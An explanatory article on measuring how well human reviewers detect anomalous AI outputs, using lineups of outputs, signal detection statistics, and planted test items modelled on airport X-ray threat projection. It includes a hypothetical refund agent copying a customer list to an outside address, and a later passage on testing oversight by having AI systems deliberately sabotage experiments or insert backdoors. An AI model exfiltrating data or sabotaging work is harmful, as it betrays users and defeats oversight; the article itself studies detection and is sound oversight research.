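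Another participant was studying a model that often repeated whole sentences across responses. Highlighting the repeated sentences made it possible to identify unusual responses from the remaining text. In the same way, similar decoys in a plot lineup make the target easier to see.

Records of an AI agent's actions may suit the method particularly well. Suppose an agent handles refund requests. In nine of its logs, it looks up the order, checks the date and issues the refund. In a tenth, it takes the same steps and then copies the company's customer list to an outside address. A judge can notice the extra step without knowing the refund policy, and short logs in aligned columns are much quicker to compare than pages of prose.

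The table sorts anomalies by whether a lineup of a system's outputs is likely to reveal them.

| Anomaly | Example | Can a lineup reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual tone or format | One reply scolds the customer | Yes, often quickly |
| Out-of-place action | One agent copies the customer list | Yes, if normal logs are alike |
| Conflicting fact | One summary says five workers, the rest three | Yes, if the judge compares that detail, but not which number is right |
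| Omission in one output | One summary leaves out the failed alarm | Sometimes, if the others mention it |
| Invented detail in one output | One summary adds a plausible witness | Only as extra content, which may be true |
| Faulty code that looks normal | One function merges back-to-back classes | Only if the judge sees the right test results or spots the faulty line |
| Error or omission in every output | All ten summaries miss the fourth worker | No |

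The answers also depend on the decoys. If the system scolds customers in half of its replies, another scolding reply will not look odd. If the agent copies the customer list in every decoy refund log, a log in which it doesn't will stand out.

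## Building and scoring a lineup of AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have hidden a suspect AI output among several normal ones and asked people to find it. In the closest one, *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), readers were told that one of two outputs came from an altered model, and the majority of three readers chose correctly in 86% of pairs for one model and 91% for another. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Mechanical Turk workers correctly picked the odd one out of three groups of images 85.6% of the time, but the aim was to check a software measure of similarity. The design below therefore combines parts of experiments with plots, words and police lineups, and nobody has tested these parts together on AI outputs.

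Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to summarize accident reports, and the supplier replaces it with a new version. The insurer wants to know whether its staff can tell the new summaries from the old ones. It picks 30 accident reports at random. For each report, the new version writes one summary, the target, and the old version writes nine decoys. Thirty reviewers then judge one lineup each.

### Defining normal

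The insurer has to write down what counts as normal before it makes any decoys. Here the normal process is the old version of the system, working from the same report with the same instructions and settings. The settings include temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between runs. If the decoys were generated at a lower temperature than the target, they would resemble one another more, and reviewers might pick the target only because its wording was more unusual.

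Other differences are easier to overlook. If the system puts the date on each summary, the insurer has to produce all ten on the same day or remove the date. If the system uses a database of past claims, both versions must use the same copy of it.

Language models also produce duplicate responses. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) reports that only 756 of 1,000 responses were unique, with ten responses collected for each of 100 prompts. Replacing duplicate decoys with fresh ones can reveal the target. Suppose both versions use one standard wording half of the time and otherwise produce a new one. After the insurer replaces the duplicates, the standard wording will almost always appear exactly once in the lineup. The target had a 50% chance of having that wording, so a judge who always picks it will find the target about half of the time, even though the two versions are identical. The insurer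 should either leave the duplicates in or discard the whole lineup, including the target.

### Length and format

Reviewers can notice a difference in length or layout without reading the text. Unless the test is about such differences, the experimenter should remove them by applying one rule to all ten items. The insurer could convert every summary to plain paragraphs and accept only those of 130 to 170 words.

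Choosing decoys to match a particular target is riskier. If a target has 150 words and the experimenter chooses decoys within 20 words of that length, the target will usually be near the middle of its lineup in length, and reviewers who look for extremes won't pick it.

Eyewitness researchers test their lineups on people who did not see the crime. In *Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification*, 28 such people read a short description, "young Caucasian male with dark hair", and chose the face in each lineup that fitted it best. Based on their choices, every lineup scored between 4.5 and 5.4 on a fairness scale from 1 (very biased) to 6 (very fair). The insurer could run a similar test by replacing every letter in the summaries with an x, which leaves only length and layout. If people still pick the target much more than a tenth of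 the time, they can identify it from its format.

Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023) object in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* that these stand-ins, unlike real witnesses, have to choose someone and know that one face may stand out. The objection is weaker here because the insurer's reviewers also know they are looking for something odd.

### Keeping people blind

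Software should place the target at random, separately for each reviewer, and nobody who talks to the reviewers should know where it is. Wells, Small and colleagues compared a lineup to an experiment and recommended this double-blind procedure in their review of police lineup research for the American Psychology/Law Society. According to Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, officers who know who the suspect is mainly influence witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler, leading them to pick the suspect. In a lineup of AI outputs, the same influence would raise the detection rate by turning wrong picks into correct ones.

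Working on a screen removes some of this risk but adds other clues, such as a file named "summary_new_07". The reviewers also must not have seen the target before. If an employee reported a strange summary and passed it around the office, everyone who read it has to stay off the panel.

### Lineups without a target

The insurer also needs target-absent lineups and a "none" option, and should tell reviewers that some lineups contain nothing odd. It can make a target-absent lineup by keeping the nine decoys from an existing lineup and replacing the target with a tenth summary from the old version. If different reviewers see the two lineups, any difference in their answers is due to the target. The eyewitness study with the 28 stand-ins also used the same fillers with and without the culprit.

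The tenth summary should be a sham target, handled exactly like a real one. If sham targets get clearly more than a tenth of the picks, something about the handling gives them away. In *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) similarly define a fair police lineup as one in which witnesses are as likely to pick an innocent suspect as any filler.

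A small experiment will detect only serious leaks. Among 30 picks from target-absent lineups, about three should fall on the sham target by chance, and seven or more would suggest a leak. If a leak doubled the rate to 20%, the count would reach seven only about 39% of the time.

### Reasons, confidence and time

After each pick, reviewers should write down their reason before they learn whether they were right. These reasons help separate detection from luck. If a reviewer picks a summary with a planted error because of its opening sentence, but the error is elsewhere, the pick was probably lucky. When the test involves a new version of the system, the reasons may also show what has changed, for example that the summaries now blame the driver more often.

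Reviewers should rate their confidence when they make their decision. In *Lineup fairness*, witnesses rated theirs immediately afterward, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Whoever runs the test should check these ratings against the results. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers judged pairs of texts, and those who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

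Response times show whether reviewers read the summaries. Ten summaries of 150 words take about six minutes to read at an average speed, so a reviewer who picks one after 40 seconds must have skimmed.

### Suspects that somebody chose

As with plots, the p-value is valid only if the target and the decoys are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which statisticians call exchangeability. The insurer's targets meet this condition because the new version wrote one summary for each report and nobody chose among them.

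An output that somebody singled out because it looked suspicious does not satisfy it. Suppose the system writes 500 summaries a day and an employee reports the strangest one. Some summary has to be the strangest of the 500 even if the system is working normally, and it will nearly always stand out among nine ordinary ones. If the reviewers judge strangeness exactly as the employee does, they will pick it unless one of the nine decoys is stranger than all 500. The probability that they pick it is

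$$\frac{500}{500+9} \approx 0.98$$

instead of 0.10. Correct picks would then show only that the reviewers and the employee agree about what looks strange.

One remedy is to choose the decoys in the same way as the suspect. Buja and colleagues recommend duplicating each step of an analysis on simulated data, and Majumder and colleagues did this by repeating their whole search for the most striking gene to make each decoy. The insurer would generate nine more batches of 500 summaries from the normal process and take the strangest summary from each. Every item in the lineup would then be the strangest of its batch of 500, so the chance rate would be 10% again.

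A person choosing from the nine batches would need about 47 hours to read all 4,500 summaries. The employee who picked the original summary should make these choices by the same standard, which is hard if the original pick was a hunch. If a software monitor flagged the original summary instead, the insurer can run the monitor on the new batches.

The batches also have to reflect how the suspect was found. If an employee read summaries until one seemed alarming, rather than choosing the strangest of 500, each decoy should be the first summary in a fresh series that alarms the same employee. If nobody knows how many outputs people looked at before finding the suspect, the insurer cannot calculate a valid p-value.

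Matching the batches changes what the test can detect. If the system normally blames the wrong driver once in every 500 summaries, about 63% of batches will contain at least one such error, so several decoys may have the same fault as the suspect. If reviewers cannot single out the suspect, the insurer has no evidence that anything unusual happened that day, even though the system still sometimes blames the wrong driver.

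When the suspicion is about a source of outputs, drawing a fresh sample is simpler. If the strange summary came from the new version, the insurer can set that summary aside and draw new ones from the same version at random, as in the design with 30 lineups.

If the insurer cares about only one summary, adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Suppose all 30 reviewers judge the same target, each with different decoys. One normal summary in twenty is stranger than 95% of the others. Reviewers who agree about strangeness would pick such a summary over nine random decoys at least 63% of the time, so a normal target could easily collect 19 of the 30 picks just because it is unusual. If the reviewers also share decoys, the insurer needs the correction by VanderPlas and colleagues.

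Planted errors require similar care, even though the experimenter knows that the target differs. The experimenter should generate all ten summaries, choose one at random and only then alter it. Choosing the summary that is easiest to alter, perhaps the one with the most numbers, would give reviewers a clue. Editing can also leave traces, such as a sentence that no longer fits the next one, so it helps to make a harmless edit of similar size in each decoy.

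### Nine correct picks out of thirty

Suppose that every reviewer has to pick a summary and that nine of the 30 pick the target. Guessing would produce three correct picks on average. Each reviewer has a different lineup, with its own target and decoys, so the binomial formula applies:

$$p = \sum_{i=9}^{30} \binom{30}{i}\, 0.1^{\,i}\, 0.9^{\,30-i} \approx 0.002$$

This is strong evidence that people can perceive a difference between the new summaries and the old ones. Seven correct picks would have been enough for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.026).

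But 21 of the 30 reviewers (70%) missed the target. If 90 of 300 reviewers had picked correctly, the miss rate would be the same, but the p-value would be far below one in a billion.

Some of the nine correct picks were probably lucky. Corrected for guessing, the share of reviewers who noticed the difference is

$$k = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.22$$

So about seven of the 30 reviewers noticed something and about two found the target by luck. The detection rate is uncertain because there were so few reviewers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%.

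If reviewers may answer "none", the p-value formula is still valid but conservative, because a reviewer who picks nothing cannot pick the target by luck. The insurer can instead count only the reviewers who picked an output. If 12 answered "none" and nine of the other 18 picked the target, the p-value is about 0.00002.

### From a lineup score to a flagging rate

At work, the insurer's reviewers see one summary at a time and decide whether to flag it. Suppose the lineup targets are bad summaries that reviewers should flag, and reviewers must again pick one item. Signal detection theory can convert their lineup score into the rate at which they would catch such summaries one at a time, but only under strong assumptions.

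As before, the evidence from normal and bad summaries follows two bell curves of equal width, here with averages of 0 and d′ and a standard deviation of 1. The conversion also assumes that each summary's evidence is independent of the others', and that the reviewer picks whichever summary gives the most. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, write the probability of a correct pick among *m* items as

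$$P_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here *x* is the evidence from the target, and φ(*x* − d′) is the height of the target's bell curve at *x*. Φ(*x*) is the probability that one decoy gives less evidence than *x*, so raising it to the power *m* − 1 gives the probability that all the decoys do. The integral adds up these probabilities over all values of *x*.

No simple formula gives d′ from the detection rate, but *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) lists values. For ten items and 30% correct, d′ is 0.87. Readers can check this with psyphy, a package for the statistical language R. Its source file *R/dprime.mAFC.R* searches for the d′ at which the integral equals the detection rate.

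The rest of the conversion is short. If a reviewer flags a share *f* of normal summaries, the expected share of bad summaries that they catch is

$$H = \Phi\left(d' + z(f)\right)$$

A reviewer with a d′ of 0.87 therefore catches about 7% of bad summaries if they flag 1% of normal ones, and about 34% if they flag 10%. The table compares these predictions with those of the guessing correction, which assumes that a reviewer either notices a bad summary with certainty or can't tell it from a normal one. Under that assumption, the reviewer notices 22% of bad summaries and flags the rest at the same rate as normal ones.

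| Normal summaries flagged | Bad summaries caught, bell-curve model | Bad summaries caught, all-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 23% |
| 5% | 22% | 26% |
| 10% | 34% | 30% |
| 20% | 51% | 38% |

Both models fit the lineup score of 30% exactly. They nearly agree at a false-alarm rate of 10% because the lineup already comes close to measuring performance there, since picking one summary out of ten is much like flagging the most suspicious tenth of a pile. In the example, the reviewers picked 30% of the targets and about 8% of the normal summaries (21 of 270 decoys). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the models' predictions differ by a factor of three because a ten-item lineup provides little information about how such a cautious reviewer would perform.

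The better model probably depends on the anomaly. A reviewer who notices that a summary stops mid-sentence can be sure it is anomalous, whereas a tone can be more or less odd. An experimenter can compare the models by giving equally skilled reviewers lineups of different sizes.

| Items in the lineup | Detection rate, bell-curve model (d′ = 0.87) | Detection rate, all-or-nothing model (*k* = 0.22) |
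|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 61% |
| 4 | 51% | 42% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 19% | 26% |

The confidence interval matters as much as the choice of model. Its ends, detection rates of 15% and 49%, correspond to d′ values of about 0.3 and 1.5. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, reviewers might catch anywhere from 16% to 57% of bad summaries. Thirty lineups are enough to show that people can see a difference, but too few to predict how well they will do at work.

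### When reviewers can answer "none"

The integral applies only when reviewers have to pick something. For lineups that they can reject, Yang and colleagues assume that a reviewer answers "none" if every item falls below the criterion. They write the criterion as γ and measure it from the center of the curve for normal items. If reviewers reject a share $r_0$ of target-absent lineups and a share $r_1$ of lineups with a target, then

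$$\gamma = z\left(r_0^{1/m}\right), \qquad d' = \gamma - z\left(r_0^{1/m}\,\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)$$

Suppose reviewers answer "none" in 70% of target-absent lineups of ten and in 60% of lineups with a target. Then the criterion γ is 1.81 and d′ is again 0.87. A normal summary exceeds the criterion 3.5% of the time, and a bad one 17% of the time. Because each target-absent lineup contains ten normal summaries, the 3.5% false-alarm rate per summary leads to a wrong pick in 30% of those lineups.

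This design also estimates the criterion, so the insurer does not have to assume a false-alarm rate. The reviewers' picks provide a check on the model, because the formulas use only the rejections. When a target is present, the model predicts that about 15% of reviewers will pick it and 25% will pick a decoy. A very different split would mean that the model is wrong.

The experiment has to be much larger, however. With 30 lineups of each kind, a gap between 70% and 60% could easily be luck.

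### Assumptions behind the conversion

The integral assumes that reviewers know which direction counts as odd, such as "too harsh". Reviewers who look for the most different summary have a harder task, because an unusually lenient decoy can also stand out. *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures* (Craven, 1992) gives simulated values for this task with 3 to 32 items. If reviewers know what a normal summary is like and pick the one furthest from it in either direction, a score of 30% among ten summaries corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 instead of 0.87. But they would face the same uncertainty when flagging single summaries, so the predicted catch rates hardly change. The rate is about 9% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and remains 34% with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

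The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is also doubtful, because some errors are glaring and others almost invisible. Yang and colleagues note that memory experiments often contradict it. If the evidence from bad summaries varied one and a half times as much as the evidence from normal ones, a lineup score of 30% would imply a catch rate of about 13% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 10% would barely change.

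The assumption that summaries provide independent evidence may matter more. All ten summaries in a lineup describe the same accident, so if it was bizarre, they will all look a little strange. This shared strangeness doesn't affect comparisons among the ten, but it can mislead a reviewer who sees only one. If the evidence from different summaries of the same report has a correlation of 0.5, reviewers who score 30% in the lineup have a d′ of only about 0.62 for single summaries. They would catch about 4% of bad summaries at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 25% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

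The psyphy function also assumes an unbiased observer, according to R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*. A reviewer who favors summaries near the top of the page will score below their real sensitivity. The conversion also assumes that reviewers have the same information and pay the same attention when they see a single summary as when they see a lineup, but reviewers often learn what to check from the decoys.

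Meier and colleagues had readers judge single outputs as well as pairs, which allows a small test of the conversion. Assuming a neutral criterion, the success rates of 86% and 91% on pairs predict accuracies of about 78% and 83% on single outputs. The actual accuracies were 80% and 79%, and with 200 outputs per model, differences of this size could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but half of the single outputs came from an altered model, and the readers knew that some might have. The test does not show that the conversion works for ten items, or for rare errors that readers have not been told about.

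### Easy decoys and varied decoys

An irrelevant difference between the target and the decoys, such as the use of bullet points, inflates the score. Police lineups have the same problem. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* reanalyzes an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues with 1,584 people, in which witnesses picked the suspect significantly more often when the fillers did not resemble him.

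The items may also vary too much or too little among themselves. Yang and colleagues separate this from fairness, since a lineup can be fair whether its members are very alike or very different. If the evidence from all ten summaries varied half as much, but the target stayed just as far from the average decoy, d′ (that distance relative to the variation) would double to 1.74 and the detection rate would rise from 30% to 59%. If the evidence varied twice as much, d′ would fall to about 0.44 and the rate to 18%.

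An experimenter could produce much of this range by changing the temperature, without changing the error or the reviewers. The decoys should vary as much as the outputs reviewers normally see if the result is to apply to daily work. Very similar decoys are reasonable for testing whether any difference exists, but the score will be higher than the reviewers could achieve with ordinary outputs.

### Reporting the result

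A p-value alone can be misleading. Tabach's experiment had a p-value of 0.0002, but judges chose the warned writer's piece in only 54% of pairs. For a choice between two items, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15. Someone with that sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch about 13% of targets, compared with 10% for someone flagging at random.

The insurer should therefore report the number of correct picks, the number of lineups and the number of items in each, along with the confidence interval. Lineup size matters because a detection rate of 30% is poor with two items but respectable with twenty. The report should also give the number of picks for each decoy, because a decoy that attracts many reviewers may explain why few reviewers picked the target. For target-absent lineups, it should give the number of "none" answers and the number of picks of the sham target.

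The insurer should also describe how it chose the targets and how many outputs anyone had looked at beforehand. It should report the model version, instructions, settings and dates for the decoys, any rule for length or format, and the exact question that reviewers answered. Without this information, nobody can judge whether the chance rate was really 10%. The insurer should also state which reviewers shared targets or decoys, because the binomial p-value is wrong if any did.

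Predicted flagging rates belong in a separate part of the report, with the model and the assumed false-alarm rate beside them. The insurer observed nine of 30 people picking the target, whereas the 7% is a predicted flagging rate for a task that none of them performed.

Publishing the lineups, with the answers in a separate file, would let readers try them and see how different the targets looked and how much the decoys varied, which is hard to convey in numbers. If the summaries contain private details of accidents, the insurer could instead publish lineups built from invented reports.

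## Planted test items in working review: airport X-rays and AI

The insurer could measure its reviewers' flagging rate directly by slipping summaries with planted errors into their ordinary work. Airports have run a test like this for at least two decades. Baggage screeners almost never see a bomb, so software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of some bags and records whether the screeners notice. Unlike a lineup, this tests people while they do their real job at its usual pace, without telling them that a particular bag contains something.

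### Weapons that exist only on the screen

The method is called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how it works. The software picks a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb, chooses a position and angle for it, and merges it with the scan of a passenger's belongings. It has to adjust the color and brightness where the weapon overlaps other objects. The screener then decides whether the bag needs a search. A screener who catches the weapon learns immediately that it was a test.

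Many countries require airports to use such a system. It shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and scores each screener by the share of projected threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test on X-ray images before they return to work.

The score measures the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate, so a screener who sent every bag for a search would get 100%. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, stress that hits and false alarms both rise when screeners become more willing to call a bag suspicious. At a checkpoint, each false alarm means a further search of the bag, which discourages careless flagging. A reviewer who can flag an AI summary with one click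 may feel no such pressure, so a company that copies the airport method should count false alarms too.

### When the test images look fake

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Other studies have found rates of about 80% to 90%. But a high score is weak evidence that screeners catch real weapons if the test images are easier to spot, and an earlier ethnographic study reported that screeners recognized some test images as artificial.

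To find out how common this was, the researchers first interviewed nine screeners about what gave the images away. Five said the software sometimes put a weapon in an impossible place or at an odd angle, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Four said some images looked unrealistic even without a technical fault, because they showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide one, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

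Then 51 other screeners rated 600 test images from the airport's machines, with at least 12 people rating each image. The researchers had deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found an artefact in 24% of the images and an unrealistic scene in 26%, with 34% having at least one of these problems. That rate was 8% when the software had projected the weapon onto a bag or suitcase and 65% when it had used loose items in a tray, such as a jacket or a laptop. A full suitcase has many places where a weapon could plausibly be, and an X-ray often doesn't show which object is on top.

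Recognizable test items can inflate a score considerably. Suppose that screeners always catch the unrealistic 34% and catch a share *h* of the rest. An overall score of 88% then requires

$$0.34 + 0.66\,h = 0.88$$

which gives an *h* of about 0.82. The screeners would be missing 18% of the realistic threats instead of 12%. If they caught only half of the realistic ones, their score would still be 67%.

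Nobody knows whether screeners catch all the unrealistic images, since the study did not compare detection rates for unrealistic and realistic ones. It does offer some indirect support, because among the images of bags, the weapons that airport screeners seldom missed over a year tended to appear in scenes that the raters found less realistic (r = −0.29). The raters may also have misjudged some images. They rarely see real bombs, so they may not know exactly what one looks like on an X-ray, and they could not report clues they responded to without noticing.

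Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the score probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch but is still suitable for comparing screeners. Those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. An employer could use the scores to decide who needs training without assuming that screeners would catch 88% of real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an article on searching for rare objects, cites a much worse result for baggage screeners, a miss rate as high as 95%. The two figures come from different sources and probably different kinds of test, so the gap between them does not measure how much projection inflates a score.

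Recognizable tests can also change what people look for. If screeners learn that a faulty edge or an impossible angle marks a test image, they can protect their scores by searching for those faults instead of weapons. Reviewers of AI summaries could do the same if planted errors always appeared in sentences that read slightly differently from the text around them. A company could check whether its planted errors are recognizable by asking people outside the review team to rate summaries with and without them for signs of editing.

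### Why people miss rare things

Even perfectly realistic test items can give a misleading score if they are much more common than real errors. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it, whereas half of the images in a typical laboratory search contain a target.

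This difference affects how many targets people find. In the experiment that first drew psychologists' attention to the problem, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the same change made misses four times as common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

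Much of the effect comes from the criterion, the amount of evidence people want before they report a target. Someone who has looked at hundreds of harmless bags tends to assume that an ambiguous shape is harmless too. Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of empty images. If only the criterion changes, and misses rise to 30%, false alarms fall to about 0.8%. The searcher can still tell targets from other objects as well as before, but reports fewer targets.

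Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people performed when 1% to 30% of images contained a target and when about half did. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one. The average shift in criterion was 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

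A stable d′ does not prove that people search just as well. The usual formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for harmless bags and bags with weapons, but weapons differ in how hard they are to see. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\Big[z(\text{hit rate}) - s\,z(\text{false-alarm rate})\Big]$$

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with weapons. When *s* is 1, the new measure equals the ordinary d′. Several studies of X-ray search suggest that *s* is about 0.6. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 professional screeners to be more willing to report a threat, d′ fell, but by the new measure the screeners were no worse at recognizing weapons.

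A screener who catches 80% of weapons with 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.1. If *s* is 0.6 and the screener becomes cautious enough to cut false alarms to 1%, the detection rate falls to about 59%, but d′ rises to 2.5. In searches like this, the caution that comes with rare targets should push d′ up, so if d′ merely stays the same, people may be searching somewhat less well.

They could do so by stopping too early, for example. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. This matters for text and code, where reviewers can skip most of the output. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 summaries may stop checking the figures in the 201st, and would then miss an error in those figures whatever their criterion.

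### A target in every lineup

A judge in a standard lineup has to pick something, so reluctance to report a target cannot lower the score. The judge also has little reason to stop looking before finding a likely candidate, because they know there is a target. The lineup therefore avoids the low-prevalence effect. This helps measure what people can see, but it makes the result a poor guide to how often they will report rare errors.

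*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that comes close to testing this directly. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in the picture most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and people frequently picked the target when there was one. But people also have to pick an item from every picture without a target, so an airport that worked this way would have to search every passenger's bag.

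Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this by adding a second question. People first picked the item most like the target and then said whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect came back in the second answer. People could evidently find the most suspicious item but were still reluctant to call it a target when targets were rare. A reviewer might likewise find the strangest of ten summaries and then decide it is probably fine.

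In *EduPanel*, the teaching experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of sound scores. They would be expected to pick the target in about 38% of ten-item lineups. If errors became so rare that the experts objected to only 1% of sound scores, they would catch about 12% of errors, assuming the same d′ of 1.13 and bell curves of equal width. They would still be expected to pick the target in about 38% of lineups.

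Enough target-absent lineups would bring the effect back. To make one summary in 1,000 faulty, an experimenter would put a target in only one of every 100 ten-item lineups. Reviewers would then read 1,000 summaries for each hit or miss, as they would in ordinary work, and the lineup would no longer save time.

### Adding targets so that people keep looking

Planted items make targets more common, so they can do more than measure performance. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them increased the detection of rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms.

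Becker and colleagues found that scattering the extra targets through the work helped about as much as presenting them in a single burst. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among L-like shapes, and one picture in ten contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed 50 additional pictures with a T into a block of 250 ordinary ones, raising the share with a target from 10% to 25%, and showed people where the T was after they had answered. People then found more of the T's in the ordinary pictures, with no clear increase in false alarms, and took slightly longer before deciding that a picture had no T.

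The benefit depended on which targets were planted. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the extra pictures contained one letter more often than the other. Detection improved mainly for the more frequent letter, and eye-tracking suggested that people had learned to direct their attention to shapes resembling it. Similarly, if a company plants only wrong numbers in AI summaries, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong numbers and score higher on the planted items without getting better at noticing when a summary leaves out a failed alarm.

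Feedback can also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted more when they were told after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens the expectation that the next picture is empty too. The last experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Threat image projection seems well designed in this respect, because screeners get feedback on planted weapons but not on each of the thousands of harmless bags.

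Planted targets may still be worse than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image. An employer therefore has to compare the cost of planting errors with the cost of a second reviewer.

### Testing the people who oversee AI

Researchers have begun to describe human oversight of AI in the same terms as baggage screening. In a 2024 article, Langer and colleagues distinguish overseers' sensitivity to errors from their readiness to report them, and point out that features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect either one. Reviewers who cannot see an error may need better training or evidence, while those who see it but say nothing may speak up if objecting is made less burdensome.

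The article extends the idea from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which are harder to plant. A wrong count of injured workers is wrong by any standard, but an AI system that shortlists equal shares of male and female applicants may be fair by one standard and unfair by another, for instance if the two groups differ in their qualifications. An experimenter therefore has to choose a standard of fairness before scoring how well reviewers detect unfairness. A reviewer who disagrees with that standard will get a low score even if they notice everything.

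Oversight may also require more than detecting errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes error detection from handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails, and from synergy, in which the person and the system do better together than either would alone. A catch rate on planted errors measures neither handover nor synergy. A reviewer might find every planted error in a loan system's decisions and still be unable to process the applications when the system breaks down.

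The EU's AI Act, which takes full effect in 2028, makes this a legal question. Article 14 requires a provider to supply a high-risk system so that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article sets no minimum detection rate.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company complies. An auditor could go through a checklist, asking whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to trust AI too much. This is cheap and companies already know how to do it, but a company could tick every box while its overseers miss most of the errors. The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers record whether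 the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should.

An experiment provides direct evidence but needs people who know how to run one, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company would have to repeat the experiment, for example after each AI system update or whenever new staff arrive. Small companies could find this especially difficult. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubts. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact.

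Planted errors could make such tests cheaper, because the reviewers keep doing their normal work and the company can run the test continuously. But the company needs a way to remove the errors afterwards. An airport's software can take the fake gun off the screen. If a reviewer approves an accident summary with a planted error, the software has to stop that summary before anyone uses it to settle a claim.

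Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If each person wrongly confirmed 56% of false matches, and they made their mistakes independently, both would confirm about 31%. If they tended to make mistakes on the same matches, both could confirm as many as 56%.

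### Planted flaws at AI companies

AI companies have a similar problem in their own work, where AI agents now write most of the code. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. For one, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors (hidden ways into a program), then report the share of these actions that the company's oversight catches. To prevent real damage, the test has to run in a sealed-off copy of the working environment, which makes it less realistic.

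Another of their measures needs no planted flaws. The company would record how much review each piece of AI work received and later count the defects that came to light. These are the system's own mistakes, so they cannot look fake. But the count misses any defects that no one finds, and Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take the most effort. It could also mislead if companies review the riskiest work most closely, since that work might still contain more defects than the rest.

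Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends using both kinds of flaw. He treats the catch rate on planted faults as a sign of whether a reviewer is competent and alert, and adds that a reviewer who never overrules a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. But a reviewer may find planted faults easier than the machine's own. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio, which can be written as

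$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the system's own flaws}}{\text{miss rate on independently planted flaws}}$$

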